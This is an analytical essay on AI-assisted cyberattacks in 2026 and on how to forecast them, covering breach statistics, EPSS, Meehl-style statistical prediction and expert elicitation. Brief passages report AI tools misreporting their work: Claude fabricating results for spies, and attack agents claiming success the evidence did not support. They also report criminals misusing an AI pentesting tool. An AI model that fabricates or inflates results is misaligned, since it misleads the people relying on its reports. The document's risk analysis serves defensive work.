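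The attackers in the September cases didn't need the strongest models either. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Mythos-class models, the type that had alarmed governments in April.

### The order of events in 2026

The Five Eyes agencies warned in June 2026 that AI would transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since released patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported that by early November the maintainers of Linux alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and British experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation.

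According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were misusing ARTEX, an open-source AI program for penetration testing, within weeks of its release in July. The program disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the program had left GitHub. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and red teams.

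In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, posted on 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's account of the post includes no figures for the rise. Some of the attacks took services offline, and others gave intruders access they could use later, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). The tool receiving the most attention was ARTEX, which attackers had reportedly used to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The agency said that following good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

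The two British statements in November may not conflict. On 3 November, officials were comparing exploitation with the large number of newly discovered software flaws, whereas the attacks in the later statement used familiar weaknesses such as forgotten access keys. Victims also need time to notice and report a break-in. But if the NCSC's later account is right, AI-assisted attacks were already rising, or about to rise, when Martin reported in September that no rise in attacks was visible.

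*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, gives preliminary counts of reports that companies had lost personal data through unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

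In the previous fiscal year, the commission received 1,256 reports, or about 3.4 per day. Reports rose slowly over the summer, then jumped fivefold between September and October. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the news site Nippon.com, people think AI tools helped attackers with many of these breaches, but the commission's table has no column for AI.

The number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports. When someone steals personal data that a company gave to a contractor, the company and the contractor may both report the theft. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a single attack on 13 November on KARTE, an online service that businesses use to handle customer information, caused data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than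 the commission had received in the six and a half months the table covers.

A private count by MM Research Institute suggests that such breaches account for only part of the problem. Cases at cloud services for businesses rose from fewer than ten a month until the summer to 52 in November, but that was only about a fifth of the month's 237 cases. The institute's total for all of November is far below the commission's for half of October, so the two evidently count different things and cannot be combined into one series.

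On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. It called the technology "Super Intelligence", a term that a presidential order requires (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been or name any victims.

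The American and British warnings are not fully independent, because the two countries share intelligence and both warnings focus on ARTEX. Japan's figures come from reports that companies must file by law, so they are useful for checking the timing but not the role of AI.

### Which doubts survived

The claim that attack numbers had not risen was reasonable in the summer of 2026 but out of date by December. Hutchins's argument that AI costs too much for criminals, which the Zero Energy results had already weakened, has also failed, because the new tools are cheap to run and the owners of stolen API keys pay for the attackers' usage.

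The evidence strongly supports the claim that attackers use old methods. The NCSC said that even the tools the AI agents ran offered nothing a typical attacker lacked. Hutchins and Larson were therefore mostly right that familiar defences still work, but defenders may have to apply them faster. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advises organisations to automatically disable stolen passwords and isolate infected machines, then have staff review the decision.

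Attackers' AI tools are still unreliable. Claude fabricated results for the spies in 2025. The agents that Sophos found reported near-universal success against security products, but the evidence didn't fully support this. The NCSC also describes the new attack tools as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future versions may be stealthier. Some of the attacks still succeeded despite these faults, and attackers can tolerate many failures if a tool is inexpensive enough.

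The evidence on whether companies exaggerate is mixed. Outsiders never confirmed Anthropic's most famous number, but the company's warning that other attackers would copy the method looks sound now that government agencies describe similar attacks. Those agencies don't sell AI models, though defending their budgets and policies could also give them a reason to exaggerate.

It is not yet clear from real attacks whether laboratory tests are realistic. The attackers the NCSC described used cheap tools to find forgotten keys and unprotected systems. Their success doesn't show whether anyone could repeat the Zero Energy result against a hardened company, since attackers with easier targets have little reason to try.

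### Why seeing no rise was weak evidence

In September 2026, a sceptic could argue that if AI were increasing attacks, somebody should have noticed. This argument is stronger the more likely people were to notice such an increase. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows why.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is already raising the number of attacks. If it is, the analyst would still expect to see no rise 70% of the time, because victims discover break-ins late and miss some altogether. If AI is not raising attacks, the chance of seeing no rise is 95%, with the other 5% allowing for a rise from some other cause. After seeing no rise, the analyst should calculate:

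probability that AI is raising attacks = (0.50 × 0.70) / (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

If AI is increasing attacks in 100 of 200 equally likely situations, the analyst would see no rise in 70 of those 100 and in 95 of the other 100. AI is therefore increasing attacks in 70 of the 165 situations with no visible rise, or 42%. Seeing no rise should lower the analyst's estimate of the probability that AI is increasing attacks only from 50% to 42%.

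With better monitoring, seeing no increase would be much stronger evidence. If monitoring missed a real increase only 20% of the time, seeing none would lower the probability of one to about 17%. Sceptics who relied on the quiet summer were in effect assuming that monitoring was good, but Sophos had warned in July that it often was not, at least for detecting AI.

A second report of no rise, such as the one in early November, adds less evidence than it seems to, because both reports could miss an increase if victims were slow to notice attacks. An analyst who treated the two reports as independent would lower their estimate to 35%, which would be too low.

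Under the original assumptions, seeing a rise in attacks is much stronger evidence than not seeing one. The analyst would see a rise in 30 of the 100 situations where AI is increasing attacks and in five of the 100 where it is not, so after seeing one, the probability that AI is increasing attacks would go from 50% to 86%. But this result depends heavily on how often attacks rise for other reasons. If that happened 20% of the time instead of 5%, the probability would increase only to 60%.

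### Why attribution stays hard

When attacks rise, analysts struggle to say how much of the increase AI caused. AI-assisted attacks could also rise without any increase in attacks overall. If criminals carry out 100 attacks a month by hand and then start using AI for 60 of them, AI-assisted attacks go from zero to 60 while the total stays at 100. To rule this out, analysts need a total count and a record of which attacks involved AI, both from the same place. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks but gave no total in the statements that Martin quotes. Japan has published totals without identifying which attacks involved AI. The two sources complement each other, but they describe different countries.

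The signs of AI in any single attack are also not very reliable. The FBI tells defenders to look for very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. Ordinary automated scripts are fast too, though they adapt less. Some ARTEX attacks include the tool's name in the messages they send, which makes them easy to recognise until the attacker changes the name. The FBI warns that attackers may disguise these labels, sometimes with reassuring words such as "authorized". Legitimate testers also use ARTEX, so finding it on a network does not prove that a criminal was there.

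These signs probably also bias the counts. Investigators most easily identify attackers who use well-known tools carelessly, and they can miss a careful attacker who asks a private open-weight model for advice and then types the commands by hand. The share of attacks in which investigators detect AI could therefore fall while the share that involve it keeps rising.

Identifying the people responsible has also become harder. The FBI cautions that a network address used in an attack may later belong to a harmless service, so an old list of addresses can implicate the wrong party. Investigators used to treat skilled, large-scale work as a sign of a state or a well-funded gang. Anthropic says this no longer works, because individuals using AI now run campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

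## Statistical rules and expert judgement

Threat assessors have to turn very different kinds of evidence, from puzzles, trials, surveys and attack records, into a forecast. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied this step by comparing experts with fixed rules that use the same information, and the rules have usually done better. Because these studies compared ways of using the same evidence, they don't show that benchmark scores should outrank the opinions of security professionals.

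### Meehl's question

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He wanted to know which predicts better, a clinician who studies a case and forms a judgement (clinical prediction) or a formula that always turns the same facts into the same forecast (mechanical prediction). He found about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as how well students would do at college or whether offenders would commit new crimes. In nearly all the studies, the formulas did at least as well as the people, although they often used only part of the information the people had.

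Meehl distinguished between collecting information and combining it, and his terms "clinical" and "mechanical" describe only how it is combined. A formula that adds up doctors' impressions is therefore still mechanical. An official who reads a page of exact measurements and forms a view is making a clinical prediction.

| | A fixed rule combines the information | A person combines the information |
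|---|---|---|
| Information from tests and records | A formula turns incident counts into a forecast | An official reads benchmark scores and raises the threat level |
| Information from people's judgements | A formula adds up red teamers' ratings of a network | A panel discusses what its members have seen and agrees on a view |

People can be good at collecting information but poor at combining it into an overall judgement. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Expert doctors examined tissue samples, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival.

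Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgement. According to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the rules were clearly better in 63 of the studies, the clinicians were better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65. When they tie, the rule is still the better choice if it costs less than the expert's time.

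Cybersecurity differs from most of these tasks because attackers adapt to what defenders do. The closest parallel in the summary may be detecting people who fake illness, where statistical rules beat clinicians by a wide margin. But a patient who exaggerates symptoms is a much weaker opponent than a criminal gang that can quickly change its tools.

### Rules with equal weights

A simple rule can predict better than experts. Dawes looked at how well an admissions committee at the University of Oregon had predicted which psychology students the faculty would later rate highly. He measured this by correlation, where 0 means no linear relation between predictions and ratings and 1 means a perfect one. The committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19. A formula using test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college reached 0.38 when its weights came from one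 part of the data and its predictions were tested on another. When Dawes gave the three inputs equal weight, the correlation was 0.48.

The committee's figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. But equal weights also beat the average human judge in the four other datasets that Dawes reports, including one in which clinical psychologists tried to tell apart two kinds of psychiatric patient.

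Inputs on different scales have to be converted to a common one before anyone adds them. The usual method is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Dawes compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Suppose that applicants average 650 on the test with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.25 (these averages and spreads are invented). The rule is then:

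applicant's score = (test − 650) / 75 + (grades − 3.5) / 0.25

The first applicant gets 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53 and the second gets 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20, so the rule prefers the second.

Equal weights work because the exact weights matter less than one might expect. If two inputs are unrelated, a rule that gives the first twice the weight and a rule that gives the second twice the weight still produce scores that correlate at 0.80. Weights fitted to past data can be better, but they are unreliable in small samples. Dawes says fitted weights beat equal weights only with about 15 to 20 past cases for each input.

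The expert is still essential, because someone has to know which facts matter and whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely. Dawes argues that the expert should choose the inputs and a formula should add them up.

### Why rules win, and when to overrule them

Dawes, David Faust and Meehl explained the advantage of statistical rules in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas people's answers change with fatigue, recent experience and the order in which they hear things. In a study of 29 clinical psychologists, the researcher built a formula for each one that imitated how that psychologist weighed the evidence. The formula predicted better than the psychologist in 26 of the 29 cases, apparently because it applied the same policy consistently.

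A well-made rule also bases its weights on recorded outcomes. Clinicians often never learn how a case turned out, and they see an unusual selection of people, so they can come to trust signs that predict nothing. Incident responders have a similar problem because they see only organisations that noticed they had been attacked and called for help.

Meehl's main exception is known as the "broken leg". Suppose a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema this week because he goes nearly every week. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive and too rare for the formula to include.

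Experts like the "broken leg" exception, which lets them override a rule when they know a decisive fact it omits, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that they use it too often. When clinicians could change a rule's forecasts, they tended to introduce more errors than they corrected. If a rule is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts and an expert reverses 20 of them at random, the expert will on average fix four errors and create 16, so accuracy falls to 68%. To break even, at least ten of the 20 reversals must fall on the rule's errors, which means finding half of all its mistakes. Reversals based on a decisive fact easily meet that standard, but those based on a vague feeling that a case is different usually don't.

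### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were very good. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but agreed on when to trust it. The environment has to be regular enough that some cues predict what follows, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback.

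Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and researchers later worked out which signs they had been using. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition, and experienced ones did no better than newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also stress that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

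The same person can have skill at one task and none at a related one. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". Their example is an auditor who is reliable on unpaid bills but much less so on signs of fraud.

A red teamer's expertise is divided in the same way. An attempted exploit usually works or fails within minutes, and the same version of a program behaves much the same way each time. After a few years, a red teamer has seen the results of thousands of attempts, so their judgement that a particular weakness is exploitable, or that an AI tool's finding is a false alarm, deserves a good deal of trust.

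Security professionals get little feedback on how AI is changing attacks across a country. Each sees only a small fraction of the attacks, learns the results months later if at all, and cannot compare the year with the same year without AI. Experience also accumulates very slowly, since each year provides only one case to learn from. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work. A professional who is superb at breaking into networks may feel just as sure about the national trend, and listeners may wrongly trust that judgement because of the professional's technical skill.

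Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them. An analyst who believes that tidy comments reveal AI-written malware faces a milder version of this problem, because each tidy script seems to confirm the belief and the analyst never learns which untidy scripts were also written by AI.

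### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Choosing which software flaws to fix first is a security problem that offers what Meehl's comparisons required, thousands of similar cases with recorded outcomes. Companies have to choose because they know about far more flaws than they can fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that a typical company closes only about 15% of its open flaws in a month.

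For years, most have relied on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers set questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether a user has to click on something. A fixed formula turns the answers into numbers. In version 3, part of it is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

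The CVSS formula adds the likely damage and caps the total at 10. CVSS is therefore a mechanical rule, but it measures how bad an attack through a flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to try one.

Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will be seen trying to exploit each publicly listed software flaw in the next 30 days. Version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, used 1,477 inputs, including the flaw's age, the software's maker, words in the flaw's description, the answers behind its CVSS score, mentions on social media and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. A machine-learning model learned how these inputs related to 6.4 million past observations of attempted exploitation, collected by intrusion sensors and by decoy systems set up to attract attackers.

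Two measures show how well a rule for choosing flaws works. Efficiency is the share of the flaws the rule selects that attackers later try to exploit. Coverage is the share of the flaws attackers try to exploit that the rule selected.

efficiency = selected and attacked / all selected

coverage = selected and attacked / all attacked

Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws and attackers will try to exploit 40 of them next month. A rule that selects 500 flaws, including 30 of the 40, has 75% coverage and 6% efficiency. A rule that selects 64, including 30 of the 40, has the same coverage but 47% efficiency, and it gives the company 436 fewer flaws to fix first.

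These invented numbers are close to the real ones for EPSS version 4, released in March 2025. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares that version with the common policy of fixing every vulnerability that CVSS rates 7 or higher.

| | CVSS 7 or higher | EPSS version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 74.6% | About the same |
| Efficiency | About 6% | 47% |
| Share of all flaws to fix | 50.7% | 6% |

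A company with fixed staff time may care more about how many of the attacked flaws it can fix with the same effort. In the test of version 3, fixing the top 15% or so of flaws as ranked by CVSS covered 33.5% of those attacked in the following month, while fixing the same number as ranked by EPSS covered 90.4%.

The fifth and latest version of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a single score for how well each version ranks attacked flaws above the rest, but no new efficiency or coverage figures. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1.0. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, an improvement of 23%. Empirical Security maintains EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in good results. EPSS scores are public, and anyone with records of attacks can check them, but the model's code and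 training data are not public, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out.

EPSS clearly beats CVSS, but both are rules, so the comparison doesn't test a rule against an expert. Unlike CVSS, EPSS was fitted to outcomes. On a similar ranking measure in December 2022, CVSS scored 0.051, while a random order would have scored about 0.04, roughly the share of flaws attacked that month. A precise formula can be almost useless for predicting an outcome it was not fitted to, even if it works well for its intended purpose.

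### What EPSS leaves out

EPSS predicts attempts to exploit a flaw, whether or not they succeed. In the formula for expected harm, it helps estimate how often attackers try a flaw, but not how likely they are to succeed or how much damage they would do. Its sensors also detect some kinds of attack better than others. Jacobs and colleagues note that most of the sensors sit at the public edge of company networks and recognise only attacks they were programmed to detect.

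This matters most for industrial equipment. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. Flaws in power-grid devices received very low EPSS scores, which they attribute to the lack of profit in attacking such devices. A grid operator who knows that a hostile state is preparing to attack has found a broken leg, since the rule learns mostly from mass attacks and has no input for that intelligence. (Some of these researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which owns one of the other systems they compared.)

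Hellsten and colleagues also summarise a less favourable test of EPSS, which used 600 flaws that Microsoft patched in 2024. Among those that later appeared in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, only 19.9% had ever received an EPSS score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no score before attackers used them. The first figure depends partly on the cut-off. Few flaws reach 0.5, and users can choose a much lower threshold. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, EPSS version 3 achieved 80% coverage with a cut-off of 0.1.

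The two tests also counted different things as exploitation. The government catalogue contained fewer than 900 flaws in late 2022, while the sensors behind EPSS detected attempts to exploit almost 8,000 in a single month. No choice of cut-off helps with a flaw that attackers use before it has a score, so a company has to depend on its other defences against such flaws.

In 2026 Anthropic advised companies to patch the flaws in the government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities first and then use EPSS to rank the rest, according to Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*. This is a sensible way to combine a statistical rule with known facts, because confirmed exploitation takes priority over a forecast and EPSS is used for the thousands of flaws that lack decisive evidence.

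Security leaders disagreed about the advice. daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* reports that some considered EPSS essential, while others thought its data lagged too far behind events and that AI had made it obsolete. The critics' worry is reasonable, because if attackers can use AI to write an exploit within hours, a rule that relies on public exploit code will often trigger too late.

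The evidence so far shows that the rule has lost some accuracy with age but has not failed. Empirical Security acknowledges that version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, version 4 was more than a year old and still ranked flaws about 20 times better than chance on the company's measure. But that test came before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn, so it does not show how well the rule works now.

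### Are benchmarks the statistical side?

The usual argument for letting benchmarks overrule practitioners mistakes a benchmark score for a prediction. It holds that benchmarks produce numbers by a fixed procedure, that practitioners rely on experience, and that decades of research show statistics beat experience. But AISI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy is an observation. Someone who concludes from it that British companies will suffer more break-ins next year has combined it with beliefs about attackers, safeguards and defences. Unless they combined these by a fixed rule, they have made a clinical prediction, and Meehl's findings count against it as much as they count against a practitioner's hunch.

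Predicting national harm mechanically would require a rule stated in advance, such as one that converts time horizons, the price of model use and last year's incidents into an expected number of break-ins. Somebody would then have to check the rule's forecasts against what happened. Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building such a rule, and EPSS meets them far better than any rule for national harm could at present.

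| Condition | Which flaws attackers will try next month | How much harm AI-enabled attacks will do to a country next year |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable inputs | Over 1,000, tested against outcomes | Disputed |
| A measurable outcome | Sensor records of attempts | No agreed measure |
| Many similar cases | About 12,000 attacked flaws a month | One result per country per year |
| Benefits that justify the cost | Yes | Probably |
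| Stable conditions | Only partly, so the model needs updating | New models every few months |

The most serious obstacle is the shortage of outcomes. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting weights for five inputs would take 75 to 100 past cases. A country that recorded one reliable total a year would need 75 to 100 years to collect them, and no country yet has a total that separates AI's contribution from everything else. Benchmarks therefore resemble CVSS more than EPSS. They can measure capability exactly and repeatably, but nobody has shown how their scores translate into harm.

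Supporters of benchmarks have a good reply from Dawes, who recommended equal weights for situations where nobody can measure the outcome. In 1974, Denver's police wanted new ammunition, but the city could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury. Researchers had ballistics experts rate each bullet on the agreed criteria, then weighted the criteria equally, and the city council accepted the resulting choice. An agency could do the same with AI by picking a few indicators, such as range results, the cost of a successful run and how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It could put them on a common scale, add them up each quarter and publish the total. This method would at least be consistent, and critics could see how the agency had reached its figure.

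Such an index could rank quarters or models from less to more worrying, but it could not give the probability of a major attack or show how much to spend on preventing one. Dawes's equal-weight rules did well in studies that measured outcomes such as student grades and psychiatric diagnoses, so using one without outcome data means assuming that it would also work for cyberattacks. The method also requires experts to know whether each indicator raises or lowers the risk. A model that is better at finding flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders fix the flaws first. If the balance of these effects differs between well-run companies and neglected ones, a rising capability score might mean less harm for some and more for others.

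Practitioners can reply that conditions are changing too fast for any rule to work. A formula fitted to Japan's breach reports from April to August 2026 would have missed the jump in October. Someone who had watched attackers start using ARTEX over the summer might have had reason to expect worse. Kahneman and Klein believe real experts are good at noticing when a situation no longer fits the usual pattern.

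However, changed conditions are not a reason to trust intuition in general. Experts also learn from the past, and most senior security professionals formed their instincts on human attackers who slept, made typing errors and cost money to employ. Their skill depends on stable conditions, just as a formula does. Dawes complained that critics often pointed to a rule's poor accuracy and assumed a person would do better, without ever identifying such a person. The sceptics who saw no rise in attacks in September 2026 were also experienced.

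If someone records outcomes, a statistical rule has an advantage over expert judgement when conditions change, because its errors are easy to count and its owners can refit it, as Empirical Security did with EPSS. An expert's judgement can become outdated without anyone noticing, including the expert. Without recorded outcomes, the rule loses this advantage and can keep producing precise-looking numbers for years after it becomes outdated.

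Researchers could get better outcome data sooner if they predicted something narrower than national harm. Japan, for example, now has enough breach reports for researchers to start learning which kinds of company attackers break into and whether that is changing, although the published figures do not show what share of the breaches involved AI.

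## Asking experts for numbers

No country has enough recorded outcomes to fit a rule for estimating the harm from AI-enabled attacks, so any numerical estimate has to rest partly on people's judgement. Structured expert elicitation makes that judgement less haphazard. If a conference chair asks five panellists how much AI has raised the risk, each may have a different attack, victim and year in mind, and the most confident speaker may sway the rest. In a structured elicitation, everyone answers the same precisely worded question, gives a range as well as a best guess, and writes down their reasons. The organisers then combine the answers by a rule they chose in advance, which in Meehl's terms is mechanical combination.

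### A Delphi study step by step

The standard procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe it in *Scalable Delphi*, each expert receives the same briefing, works alone and returns an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary, without names, of how far the estimates agree and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle.

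Suppose five experts estimate how many of every 100 ransomware attempts against small firms succeed, and they answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30. The summary shows that the fifth expert counted only attempts that had got past the email filter. In the next round she answers 6, and the expert who had said 3 moves to 5 after reading her argument about firms without backups. The average falls from 8.8 to 4.4, mostly because the fifth expert is now answering the same question as the others.

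Keeping estimates anonymous makes it easier for a junior analyst to disagree with a famous one. But if the group ends up agreeing, that doesn't prove its estimate is accurate, since people may move towards the group's average simply because it is the average.

A newer version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), lets the experts talk to one another between two rounds of estimates. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. People tend to be less overconfident when they choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it than when they have to produce a 90% range.

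A study that questions experts in three rounds usually takes three to four months. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts several years.

### Cooke's method of weighting experts

A Delphi panel normally gives every member's estimate equal weight, although some experts are better at estimating than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure how well each expert estimates, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Alongside the real questions, the experts answer test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

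For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke compares these shares with the shares that actually occur, s1 to s4:

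D = s1 ln(s1 / 0.05) + s2 ln(s2 / 0.45) + s3 ln(s3 / 0.45) + s4 ln(s4 / 0.05)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a D at least this large by bad luck. (With N questions, 2 × N × D approximately follows a standard statistical distribution, chi-squared with three degrees of freedom.)

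Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information, which measures how narrow the ranges are. Suppose that an expert's 90% range lies in the middle of all the plausible values and covers a share w of them, with the best guess at its centre. The score is then:

information = 0.9 ln(0.9 / w) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / (1 − w))

Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. In this invented example, three experts answer 20 test questions.

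| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plausible values in the 90% range | One fifth | One tenth | One half |
| True answers in the four bands | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0, 10, 10, 0 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Information | 1.15 | 1.76 | 0.37 |
| Product | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Weight | 78% | 15% | 7% |

B gives the most precise answers, but six of the 20 true values fall outside B's ranges, when only two should. C's ranges always contain the true value but are too wide to be very informative. Suppose the real question is whether a certain kind of attack will cause more than $1 billion of damage next year, and A, B and C put the chance at 10%, 60% and 30%. The weighted average is 33% with equal weights and 19% with Cooke's weights.

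Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They calculated weights from some of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. The weighted forecasts did better because their ranges were narrower, though they were somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke was also judging his own method, on the qualities it is designed to produce. The result is still good evidence that weighting can make a panel's answer more precise without ruining its accuracy, but it doesn't overturn Dawes's finding that equal weights are hard to beat.

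Test questions for cybersecurity would be easy to write. Experts could estimate how many breach reports Japan's regulator will receive next month, or how many flaws the US government will add to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Experts who do well on these might not do well on questions about AI's effect, but a very bad score would be a useful warning. The two main attempts to estimate harm from AI-enabled attacks didn't weight experts by their scores on such questions.

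### SaferAI's nine attack models

The non-profit SaferAI led the more ambitious attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine attack scenarios by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The scenarios range from hobbyists sending phishing emails to a leading state spying on its rivals. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

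To calculate the probability that an attack succeeds, the researchers started with the 14 tactics in MITRE's catalogue, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. They kept only the tactics where failure would end the attack. They then multiplied the chances of success at each remaining step, each estimated assuming the previous step had worked.

They first estimated every quantity for attackers without useful AI, drawing on incident data and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model. They then used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to connect the quantities to what AI can do. BountyBench consists of 40 real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. The experts saw benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated, for each task, how the quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve it and all the easier ones.

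Nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. They gave a range and reasons for each estimate, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The researchers couldn't afford human panels for the other eight scenarios, so they simulated experts by giving the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional biographies and asking it to answer as each person.

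To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the yearly harm. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible harm. Each calculation uses only one expert's answers because someone who expects many attackers may also expect many attempts, and mixing answers from different experts would hide that connection.

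With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by hobbyists showed the largest relative increase. An AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks would raise losses considerably further. No single quantity explained the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more, although RAND's trial had tentatively suggested that it would. But eight of the nine results are a language model's guesses, so they are poor evidence against a trial with real people.

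In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, AI seemed to reduce the harm. The simulated experts gave a possible reason, which was that the AI tools of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers calculated the average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

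average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI is at least 100 attacks a year, most likely 200 and at most 1,500, which gives an average of 400. If a simulated expert predicts no effect from AI but gives a narrower range of 150 to 250, with 200 still most likely, the average falls to 200. Expected harm halves because the new range leaves out the worst cases. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

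The human panel's estimates varied widely. The average estimate of harm was higher than at least three quarters of the estimates because a few very high values raised it a lot. The experts disagreed much more about counts and damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Their disagreement about counts and damage also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

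Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This doesn't identify the best experts, since someone with inside knowledge can be right to disagree confidently with everyone else. Test questions like Cooke's could have helped tell such a person from a stubborn one.

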